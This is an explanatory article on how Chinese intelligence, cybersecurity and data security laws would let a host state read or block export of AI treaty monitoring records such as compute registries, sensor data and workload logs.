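# State access to AI treaty monitoring data under data localization and intelligence laws

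## What AI treaty monitoring would record and where the records would be kept

State access to AI treaty monitoring data concerns which government agencies could read the records that an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would create, and under what law. Research groups have drafted agreements that would cap or halt the most advanced AI development. Rival governments would not take each other's word on compliance, so these drafts rely heavily on verification, which means checking that a party is doing what it promised. Verification would produce lists of AI chips, measurements from data centres, and logs of what the chips have run. Operators would create most of these records in the host state, the country where the monitored data centre and its monitoring equipment are located. The host state's laws may let its security services read the records and may stop anyone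 from sending them abroad.

China and Russia have the most relevant laws, though the United States and Britain hold comparable powers. No AI treaty with this kind of monitoring is in force as of December 2026, so any account of how these countries would treat such records is an inference from legal texts and from what their governments have done with other data.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Britain, which takes over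 the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, is seeking a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but do not mention monitoring chips.

### Why monitor compute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, usually measured in specialised chips or operations performed. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those onto a drive and carry them across a border. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, argues for monitoring compute because it is a physical asset, so states can place checkable controls on it more easily than on data or algorithms. Training one of the most capable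 models takes thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers, housed in buildings that use a great deal of power.

The fullest treaty text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. No one could keep more than 16 "H100-equivalents" together outside a monitored facility. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The draft allows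 clusters of up to this size outside monitored facilities because 16 H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall about threefold every year, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, observes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that some models now gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split a large run across many small data centres at little cost. These problems push monitoring towards smaller sites and more kinds of use, which increases the number of companies that would hold treaty records.

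Some monitoring is possible without the cooperation of the country being monitored. Satellites can find a large data centre, and intelligence agencies can estimate its power supply. But Harack and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot reliably learn what a state's chips are computing, and that rules about computation therefore depend on cooperative verification, in which the inspected side supplies evidence about itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including energy monitoring, data centre inspections, chip location tracking and automatic reports from the chips themselves. Later research has mostly focused on how to combine such methods and make them work against a government that intends to cheat. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and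 other researchers, describes mechanisms of varying maturity that still need research and testing.

### The compute registry

A compute registry lists AI chips or data centres with their owners, locations and sometimes users. It resembles a national vehicle register.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how states might build a list of chips. Owners could declare their chips and inspectors could visit to count them, or inspectors could monitor the factories so that each new chip is listed when it leaves the production line. Inspectors could then install cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers in several countries. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server's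 signal cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. However, the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

An accurate and complete chip registry sets an upper bound on estimates of how much training a country could carry out. Completeness is hard to establish because a list of declared chips is no evidence about undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for undeclared chips by other means, such as supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Even a perfect registry doesn't show what the chips have been used for.

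A single registry entry would disclose the owner, the site and the number of chips, plus the names of customers if the registry has a field for users. Much of that might be public already. The whole list is far more sensitive because it shows how much computing power a country has and where it is. Daley warns that a foreign government could combine such an inventory with information on how the chips connect and how busy they are to learn how fast its rival can mobilise compute and which facilities support national-security work. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures one side about compliance can also show it where the other is vulnerable in a later war.

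### Sensor data

Sensor data are collected at a data centre for verification and include power draw, network traffic and camera footage. They are attractive because a verifier can collect them without seeing anyone's code.

The method relies on a difference in network traffic between training a model and running one. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's internal numbers, which requires very fast connections between them. Answering users' questions in text takes much less traffic in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical limit based on this difference. A group of, for example, 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for the corrections that a large training run must exchange. A traffic meter on the outside link would then provide evidence that the group had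 not joined such a run.

Power readings are weaker evidence. Wasil and colleagues thought in 2024 that a verifier could estimate how many operations a site had performed from its energy use, but only precisely enough to catch large violations. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to tell types of job apart by power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise them. They propose giving verifiers temporary access to some of the code. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their paper, verifiers who had seen sample jobs from a particular data centre could work out which patterns of power and network activity go with innocent use there, then monitor from outside with more confidence. The least intrusive kind of record would therefore work best after a fairly intrusive visit.

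*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes collecting sensor data on a much larger scale. A standing network would gather power-grid data, chip export data, patterns in the use of cloud services and voluntary measurements from operators, with on-site inspections as a backstop. The paper draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, in which inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one state to another. Those treaties covered weapons and materials, so the finding is weak evidence about whether remote monitoring would work as well on chips, which can switch between harmless and forbidden work within hours.

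A power curve that looks harmless on its own becomes more informative when the data cover months. Daley notes that a series of reports, even aggregate ones, may disclose the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages may indicate how reliable a country's computing base is. A government that combined the sensor stream with satellite images, hiring notices and publications could start to guess when the next model was due. It could also store the data and analyze them with better methods later. Cameras pointed at the racks would film the technicians who work there, so the footage would also show who was at work and when.

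### Workload logs

A workload log records what jobs a set of chips ran, for whom and for how long. It is the strongest evidence of compliance and the most revealing of the three.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called "compute accounting". The operator logs every job, and a verifier tests whether the log is true, for instance by re-running a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. The operator then subtracts the verified chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) from the total that the site could have supplied. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, nobody has to prove directly that no such run happened. Scher and Thiergart admit that a data centre secure enough for both sides to trust is "a tall order". Showing that the remainder is too small also gets harder as training becomes more efficient.

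A minimal log might hold only job numbers, customer names, chip counts and times. To test the log by re-running a job, a verifier would also need the job's code and data. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a party would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it started and provide all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The treaty's technical body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training.

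Anyone who reads such files would learn who the customers are and what they are building. The files would also show which research directions a laboratory has dropped and which have received more chips. If jobs carry their submitters' account names, the files would show which employees work on what. Daley writes that the monitor would see how a laboratory "organizes its most valuable industrial process". He would like monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, but considers it conjecture whether they could do this against a hostile state.

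Daley and the arms control scholars focus on foreign inspectors, but the host government could also learn from the records. It would probably know a good deal about its data centres before any treaty existed. Treaty records would add to that knowledge because they would cover individual jobs, follow a standard form, and include foreign tenants who rent chips in the country as well as local firms. They would also show officials exactly what the verifiers can see, which would help a government that intends to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, namely that centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training runs and lists of researchers could all serve authoritarian abuse, but they argue that an unrestrained race to superhuman AI carries a greater danger of such abuse.

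### Custodians, orders and keys

In Daley's version of a treaty, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, in which later changes leave a trace. Each organisation would be the custodian of its records, meaning that it physically holds them and can be ordered to hand them over. The treaty would thus depend on domestic law for the records to exist, and other laws in the same country would determine who else may see them.

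Data localization laws require certain data to be stored inside a country and often limit sending it abroad. For example, a government might require airlines to keep its citizens' booking records on servers within its borders. An airline based abroad might then need official permission to send a copy to its headquarters.

Compelled access is a state's legal power to obtain data from a custodian that has not volunteered it. For example, a telephone company that receives an order for a suspect's call records must comply or face a penalty.

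Key custody refers to who holds the encryption keys that make stored data readable. If a cloud company holds the key to a user's backed-up photographs, a state can order the company to hand over the photographs. If only the user holds the key, the company can comply only by handing over a file it cannot open. Key custody was a central issue when Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data into China in 2018.

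Localization and compelled access are separate rules, and a country can have one without the other. The combination matters for treaty records because localization makes access orders easier to enforce. If a company has no office, staff or equipment in the country, a security service that wants a file can write to the company, but may then have to ask a foreign government for help, which that government can refuse. If the records are stored locally, officers can enter the building that houses the server, and the state can question or prosecute the custodian's employees or withdraw the custodian's licence. Even without localization, a company with a large local business may give in to an order for records on a server abroad.

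Encryption can keep anyone who lacks the key from reading a record, but it does not prevent officials from taking the server away, deleting the file or forbidding its export. Any of these actions can leave the verifier without the record.

### A hypothetical data centre and five questions

A hypothetical data centre has 20,000 AI chips, each about as fast as an H100. The chips alone would have cost about $625 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The site is in a country that has joined an AI treaty, and a local company runs it. The company holds the site's entry in the compute registry. Sensors record power draw and network traffic and send the data to a server in the same building, where the company also keeps encrypted workload logs. The example leaves open for now who has the keys to the logs, because this could differ between countries.

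Under the MIRI draft's thresholds, a verifier would need to follow such a site closely. With every chip at full speed, the site would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. At half speed, a more realistic rate, it would take 28. The site would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level above which a run needs advance approval, in about eight minutes at full speed, so nearly any serious training job would have to be submitted to the treaty body with its code and data. The site has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and a forbidden run could use as few as 280,000 of them, or 2%. To rule out such a run, the logs would have to account credibly for more than 98% of the month's chip-hours, and for a larger share if a violator could spread one run over several months. Such logs would be close to a complete record of the site's activity.

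How exposed these records would be depends on the law of the host state, and five questions bring out the differences between countries.

1. Who is the custodian and where is the record? The answer identifies the person on whose desk an order would land. In the example it is the local company for all three records. A second copy of the registry entry at a treaty office abroad would protect against loss, but would do nothing to shield the copy at home.

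2. Who holds the keys? If the local company can decrypt the workload logs, then so, in effect, can anyone with the power to give the company orders. Keys in the hands of a foreign verifier would keep the contents from the host state, unless its law requires the company to be able to produce readable data.

3. Who can order disclosure, and does a court decide? A judge who must approve each request can turn one down or narrow it. An agency that signs its own orders faces no such check from outside. In some systems the agency has its own connection to the operator's equipment and need not ask the company for anything.

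4. Can the custodian refuse or tell anyone? A right of refusal is worth little if using it costs the company its licence. Secrecy matters as much, because a company that may not mention an order cannot warn the verifier, who would go on treating the logs as confidential after a security service had read them.

5. May the record leave the country? The verifier's analysts may be abroad, and an export ban would force them to work at the site or to settle for a summary that the host state had cleared. The treaty itself may not help them: Scher and colleagues, to protect the inspected side's secrets, would bar inspectors from taking any data out of the training facility.

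## China's National Intelligence Law and the duty to cooperate

If the hypothetical data centre were in China, foreign governments would probably object first to the National Intelligence Law, which obliges every organisation and citizen to help the country's intelligence services and keep those services' secrets. Hardly anyone disputes that this duty exists, but lawyers and analysts disagree about how far it reaches and what happens to someone who refuses. Two specialists in Chinese law think the law's wording makes little practical difference.

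### Origins

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. The public had about three and a half weeks to discuss it. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017), a briefing from that August, calls the process "secretive even by Chinese standards" but regards the law as partly an attempt to catch up by consolidating practices that other countries had built up decades earlier. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the law was the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic. China's intelligence services had been operating, and asking for help, long before 2017.

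The legislature amended the law in April 2018, in a package that changed six statutes, but did not change the articles on cooperation. The amended text, the National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2018), adds the veterans' affairs and medical insurance departments to the bodies that help resettle people who have served the intelligence agencies. JETRO's Japanese translation, *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026), last updated in March 2026, still gives the 2018 version as the latest.

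### What the services may ask for and take

Article 5 gives the law's powers to the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence, but does not name individual agencies.

Article 7, which made the law famous, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret any intelligence work secrets they know. (The rough English version in the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) garbles the secrecy duty, so that the secrets appear to be "known to the public".) The law defines neither "intelligence" nor "support". "Intelligence" could be read broadly, since Article 2 lists the political regime, territorial integrity, people's welfare and sustainable economic development among the interests that intelligence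 work protects. A list of the country's AI chips would relate to several of these interests.

Under Article 14, the intelligence services may ask the organisations and citizens concerned for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require", and English-language writers have used both. The article doesn't call for a written order or a stated purpose, and it doesn't appoint anyone outside the services to decide what is necessary.

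Article 16 applies more directly to files that already exist. Intelligence officers on a lawful task, once they have approval and have shown their credentials, may enter restricted premises, question organisations and individuals, and consult or take files, materials and articles. The approval must follow "relevant state regulations", which the article does not identify. The file's custodian has no stated right to see the approval, and none of the law's 32 articles gives a court any role. Article 15 allows covert technical surveillance after "strict" approval procedures, again without naming who approves.

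Article 17 lets officers use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings. Where necessary, they may also set up workplaces and equipment there. They must return the property afterwards, pay for its use and compensate for any damage. Article 10 allows the services to work inside and outside China, by whatever lawful means the work requires.

### Limits, complaints and penalties

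The main limit on intelligence work is Article 8, which requires it to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. Under Article 27, anyone may report an abuse, and the authority that receives the report must investigate and tell the complainant the result.

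*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner 2017) notes that the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over one, and that companies may have to take their complaints to the intelligence agencies themselves. A company could therefore probably complain only after handing over the data.

Article 28 sets penalties for obstructing intelligence work, and Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets connected with it. Intelligence services can recommend that the offender's employer take disciplinary action, or the police or state security organs can issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. More serious cases can lead to prosecution.

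The law does not settle whether a plain refusal counts as obstruction. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, thinks it probably doesn't. *No, New York Times* (Clarke, 2026) quotes his reasoning. China's Criminal Law makes obstructing officials a crime when it involves violence or threats or has serious consequences. The implementing rules for the 2014 Counterespionage Law made a failure to assist punishable only if it amounted to intentional obstruction or involved violence or threats. Daum infers that the Intelligence Law sets the same limit. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, is less sure and answers "maybe yes, maybe no".

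The wording gives Daum some support. The 2014 Counterespionage Law stated that people whom investigators asked for evidence of espionage "may not refuse" (translation by China Justice Observer, 2020). The Intelligence Law omits this phrase, although its drafters had the earlier law as a model. But the omission protects a company very little if the same state security officers can call their inquiry counterespionage and rely on the stricter law.

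### Defence or offence

Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese policing, reads the law as a shift from defence to offence. He points out that the Counterespionage Law told organisations to prevent and stop spying and told citizens to preserve national security and not harm it, while the Intelligence Law obliges both to help China's services collect intelligence. He doesn't treat the powers of entry and inspection as new, because the Counterespionage Law already contained similar ones. He also found that the drafters had retreated slightly from the May 2017 draft, which expressly listed "enterprises" and social "groups" among those who had to assist. The final text has only "organizations". This change probably helped companies little, since a company is an organisation on any ordinary reading.

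The Chinese law professor Gu Bin took the opposite view in the *Financial Times*. The Diplomat (2019) quotes him as writing that "national intelligence work must be defensive in nature". The best textual support for this is Article 11, which directs the services to collect intelligence on foreign-backed acts that endanger China's security and interests, so that the state can prevent, stop and punish them. However, the duty to help in Article 7 covers all "national intelligence work", and the first purpose that Article 2 gives for such work is to inform major national decisions, which need not be defensive. Together with the power in Article 10 to operate abroad, this makes Tanner's reading more natural.

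Gu's reading would do little to protect treaty records even if it were right. Foreign verifiers with sensors in a Chinese data centre are an obvious subject for counterintelligence, and an intelligence service that wanted to know what they could see could easily claim a defensive purpose.

Some critics claim much more than the law's text supports. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, treats Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. Article 7 imposes a duty to cooperate but does not order anyone to steal. In December 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Chinese law requires any Chinese national to share information with the intelligence services. Clarke replied that every citizen has a theoretical obligation to cooperate, but that it would be "preposterous"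 to conclude that every citizen is actually doing so.

### The Huawei opinion

The most detailed argument for a narrow reading of the law came from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Huawei had a great deal to lose, because several governments were considering whether to keep it out of their networks. In May 2018 it gave the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a 37-page opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, set out four of the opinion's claims and asked other lawyers about them.

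1. No Chinese law empowers the authorities to make Huawei build hidden access routes, or "backdoors", into its equipment. This is right in the sense that no statute mentions backdoors. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate.

2. Chinese law protects the legitimate interests of businesses. Articles 8 and 19 do contain such language. But Article 25 provides compensation for organisations that lose property by helping the services, which would be an odd provision if a company could decline whenever helping would harm it.

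3. The law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Paul Haswell of Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong dismissed the territorial question as "a red herring", since anyone who turned down the Chinese state would face consequences whatever the law provided.

4. Counterterrorism and counterespionage laws have a clear and specific scope. Yang answers that China has interpreted "national security" broadly enough to investigate charity workers and Chinese staff of foreign media.

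The first and third claims were central to much of the argument about Huawei, but they have almost no bearing on a compute registry. The data centre is in China, and nobody needs a backdoor to read a file in the company's own office. Lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially difficult to refuse a request for data stored in the country. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing law firm, said it "cannot refuse". In 2019 a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs offered the reassurance that China asks its companies to obey local law when they operate abroad, but a data centre in China is subject to Chinese law.

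The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion and thought its analysis sound, but noted that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. According to Sinopsis's *Lawfare by proxy*, the review also carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on how that law applied. *Lawfare by proxy* questions Zhong Lun's independence because of its managing partner's position in the Communist Party. Clarke wrote a reply of more than ten pages in March 2019. In a post reproduced on the web page *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, he said he did not find the opinion convincing, and added that another American scholar, Jacques deLisle, had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei's position.

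The FCC rejected Huawei's argument in June 2020 in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the order that barred the use of federal telecoms subsidies for Huawei equipment. It reasoned that the Intelligence Law is vague where a narrow reading would need it to be specific. It also noted that Huawei's own expert had conceded that his view was purely legal and did not consider political realities. The order is better evidence of risk than of what Chinese law means, because the FCC had to decide only whether Huawei was a security threat and stated that its conclusion would stand even if the law had a more benign interpretation.

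### Does the wording matter?

Clarke and Daum both accept that the law creates a duty to cooperate and that its enforcement provisions are weak or doubtful, but neither thinks this weakness helps anyone who receives a request. Clarke argues that the state can use threats that have no legal basis, and that citizens know this. Daum writes that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces and could not rely on the courts for a remedy. The FCC took a similar view of the courts, and quoted China's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, as urging them to resist the Western idea of "judicial independence".

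The Chinese government defends the law by pointing to the limits in its text. In February 2019, a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that the law also obliges the intelligence services to act lawfully, respect human rights and uphold the interests of individuals and organisations (Global Times (2019)). Article 8 does say this, but a company can use it to turn an officer away only if an independent body will enforce it, and the critics argue more convincingly that none will.

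An amendment exempting treaty records from Article 7 would therefore remove an officer's clearest legal ground for demanding a record, but the officer would still have the practical means of getting it.

There are too few known uses of the law to test any of these views. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request, other than by leaving China. A partner at a Chinese law firm said there was "no such case in China" and no way to litigate one. Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare, so the lack of a published precedent is normal. The best-known example of a company handing over data predates the law. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo provided information about his emails.

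Articles 7 and 29 discourage recipients of intelligence requests from discussing them, and Tanner warned in 2017 that officials might circulate the implementing rules only internally. Outsiders therefore cannot know how many requests the intelligence services make, how often companies negotiate or quietly refuse, or whether anyone has been detained under Article 28. The absence of known refusals could mean that everybody complies or that the services rarely ask.

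### A request for the registry entry

An officer of the Ministry of State Security might want the data centre's registry entry, including the names of the centre's customers. The government would probably already have much of the entry, so the officer would mainly gain the customer list and any recent changes. Under Article 16, the officer would need approval from an authority that the law does not identify, and could then show a credential at the door, ask a manager about the entry and take a copy. Article 14 would allow further requests, such as asking the company to report each new customer.

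"Assistance" can also include more than handing over information. Nothing in Article 14 expressly stops an intelligence service from asking the company to leave some chips off the list, and false entries would damage the treaty more than copied ones. If the law implementing the treaty made false entries illegal, the company could argue that the request violated Article 8, but it would have to argue this to the officials who made the request.

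The company could not reliably refuse. The law gives it no right to do so, and its best argument would be Daum's, that a polite refusal is not obstruction. Locking the server room or deleting the file would be much harder to defend. Even if Daum is right about Article 28, the company would still depend on the state for its licences and contracts.

The officer could bypass the company and approach the Chinese employee who maintains the entry, because Article 7 applies to citizens as well as organisations. The FCC order cites a 2012 congressional report on Huawei, which warned that Chinese intelligence "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers". The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, has told American firms that China's security laws may compel their locally employed Chinese staff to assist. Foreign ownership of the data centre would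 therefore not remove the problem. The duties that Articles 7 and 14 place on individuals apply only to citizens, but Article 16 allows officers to question any individual, including a foreign employee.

Telling the verifier about the request would be riskier for the employee than quietly refusing it. The law does not specify whether the existence of a request is itself an intelligence work secret, and a cautious employee would assume that it is. If so, the employee could not safely tell even the company's management, which might then assure the verifier in good faith that nobody had seen the entry. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) adds a second risk because it defines espionage to include illegally providing data related to national security. A treaty could make it legal to send the registry entry to a foreign verifier, but an employee who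 warned the verifier about a request from the security services could still face an espionage investigation unless the treaty's domestic legislation also protected such warnings.

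## China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law

The National Intelligence Law lets officers request the data centre's records, but it has no rules on where the company must store them or whether it may send them abroad. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, and the Data Security Law, in force since 2021, set those rules, and both also require companies to help the police and security services. Under these laws, a sensor reading might need a formal government assessment before it could go to a foreign verifier, while a Chinese security officer would need only an approval whose procedure the laws do not describe.

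### Help for the police and the security services

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. They changed many article numbers, so older commentary uses the old numbers. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is an English translation of the current text.

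Article 30 (formerly 28) of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security when they lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. Article 76 defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, and a network as any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits or processes information. The company running the hypothetical data centre is clearly a network operator. A treaty body that owned the sensors and their server might be one too, and would then have to give the same help unless the treaty gave it immunity.

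The Cybersecurity Law's duty to provide technical support is narrower than the duty in the Intelligence Law, because it binds network operators and not every citizen. But the support can go further than handing over a file. The law doesn't list what it includes, so officers could plausibly ask the company to explain the file format, open an account for them or decrypt logs with a key that it holds. Even if only the verifier had the key, officers might ask the company to help them read the sensor data before it is encrypted.

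Article 23 (formerly 21) of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to monitor their networks and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Even if a treaty provided for early deletion of traffic measurements, an operator could still have to keep similar records.

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not. Under Article 35, when the police or state security need data for national security or a criminal investigation, they must complete "strict approval formalities" and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, noted in *China's 'Data Security Law (Draft)'* that the draft outlined this procedure without giving details. The final text still refers only to the "relevant provisions of the state".

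### Which records must stay in China

A strict duty to store data in China applies only to operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure or leaks could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. Article 33 (formerly 31) of the Cybersecurity Law gives telecoms, information services, energy, transport, water, finance and government services as examples, and leaves the exact scope to the State Council, China's cabinet. A large AI data centre could qualify because it provides an information service or because a leak from it would damage national security. A site that only trained models for one company would be less likely to qualify than one that also ran a bank's payment systems.

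Under Article 39 (formerly 37), these operators must store in China the personal information and "important data" that they collect or generate there. They may provide such data abroad only if business needs make it truly necessary, and only after a security assessment. It is unclear whether sending readings to a treaty verifier would count as a business need. Another law or administrative regulation can override the article, so China could exempt treaty data without amending the Cybersecurity Law.

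Other companies have no general duty under these laws to keep their data in China, but they cannot freely export important data. *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (Sabio, 2025) is a translation of the State Council rules that have supplemented both laws since January 2025. Article 37 requires important data to pass the same kind of assessment before export, whoever holds them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, organises these assessments. It is both a government agency and an organ of the Communist Party.

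### Important data and core data

Article 21 of the Data Security Law grades data by their economic and social importance and by the harm a leak or misuse would cause. The 2025 regulation defines important data as data that may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. The data must also belong to a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale.

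Core data are subject to stricter management. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines them as data "related to national security", the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Read literally, this is hardly narrower than the definition of important data, because anything that may directly endanger national security is also related to it. In practice, the boundary depends on official catalogues and decisions.

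National authorities coordinate the catalogues, while regions and government departments draw up the specific lists for their areas and industries. Companies must identify and declare their important data, and the responsible authority confirms the classification by notifying the company or publishing the classification. Zhou, Gao and Zhao, of the Chinese law firm JunHe, summarise the CAC's 2025 guidance in *An Overview of the Developments in China's Data Security and Important Data* (2026). Under this guidance, a company faces no penalty for failing to declare its data if no rules exist for its sector and no authority has told it to declare. It also does not need the export assessment for important data until an authority has notified it or published the classification.

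Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025) describes this as a safe harbour. It ends when the notice arrives, and a company that wants to continue exporting must apply for an assessment within two months. The arrangement is fairly generous to an ordinary exporter, but it means a treaty verifier's data stream could be lawful for years and then need permission because of a single official notice.

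### Easier exports since 2024

China has considerably relaxed its export rules for ordinary business data, as Cory (2026) describes in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Rules issued in March 2024 exempted certain transfers needed for trade, contracts and emergencies. They also raised the number of people whose information triggers a mandatory assessment from 100,000 to one million. Free-trade zones may publish "negative lists" of restricted data, and companies there may export anything not listed. By June 2025, five places had published lists covering 17 sectors. Cory, a trade-policy consultant, thinks the changes have not yet been commercially significant. None of the exemptions in the 2024 rules covers important data.

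Important data can still leave China with the CAC's approval. According to CAC figures published in English in SESEC's *Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies*, the CAC had completed 298 assessments by March 2025. Of these, 44 involved important data, and seven of the 44 (15.9%) failed. The approval rate was lower for individual data items, with the CAC approving 325 of the 509 items listed in the 44 applications (63.9%). Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the CAC said it had approved over 90% of all data exports in 2024. Most of the failures were for lack of the individual consent that the law requires.

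These figures show that classification does not amount to a ban. They are weak evidence about treaty data, though, because companies that expected a refusal may never have applied, and sending measurements to a rival government's inspectors differs from sending research data to a head office.

The authorities also enforce the rules. In 2025 they penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' personal information to France without completing any of the required procedures. According to Zhou and colleagues, commentators regard this as the first publicly reported penalty for unlawfully exporting personal information from China.

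### Would a treaty inspectorate fall under Article 36?

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists it as a blocking statute, a type of law that prevents companies from obeying foreign orders. Article 36 covers all data stored in China, so a record that isn't important enough to need an export assessment may still need this approval.

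The article's scope is uncertain. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) says the article may cover foreign parties gathering evidence for civil disputes as well as government authorities. The firm expected official guidance to follow. Five years later, Cory writes, still citing the firm's analysis, that the law does not specify what counts as a transfer to a foreign authority or how to obtain approval. An inspector who read the sensor data on a screen inside the building might therefore need permission too.

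Whether a treaty inspectorate is a "foreign law enforcement body" would depend on who ran it. If the verifiers worked for the US Commerce Department, which also enforces American export controls, Article 36 would probably apply. An international secretariat is harder to classify. DigiChina's translation refers to the institutions "of foreign countries", which seems to exclude an organisation that China had joined. The official English version in the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) refers to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body", which could include one. Unlike an ordinary law enforcement body, the secretariat would check whether a state was complying with the treaty and would not prosecute anyone. Article 36 is probably better read as not covering such a secretariat, but no published decision is known to support this. A cautious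 company would ask for approval anyway, particularly if the secretariat could share its findings with foreign governments.

The article applies to data "stored" in China. A sensor that transmitted directly to a foreign server and kept no local copy might fall outside it. The rules on important data would still apply, because they cover anything collected or generated in the country. The hypothetical data centre keeps its readings on a server in the building, so it could not avoid the article this way.

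A treaty would help because Article 36 directs the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined. But Article 36 still requires approval, so the treaty or its implementing law should grant it in advance. A clause in the 2025 regulation is more useful because it lets a treaty's terms override the domestic conditions for exporting personal information. The regulation has no such clause for important data, so under the current rules a treaty could more easily permit the export of technicians' names than of their data centre's power readings.

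### Do the rules bind the state?

Cory told the commission, which advises the US Congress, that in China's data laws "the obligations run one way". Companies must classify and protect their data and ask permission to export it, while the state has no equivalent constraint, which he considers deliberate. Like the critics of the Intelligence Law, he points to the lack of independent courts, and he adds that nothing requires disclosure when the state obtains data.

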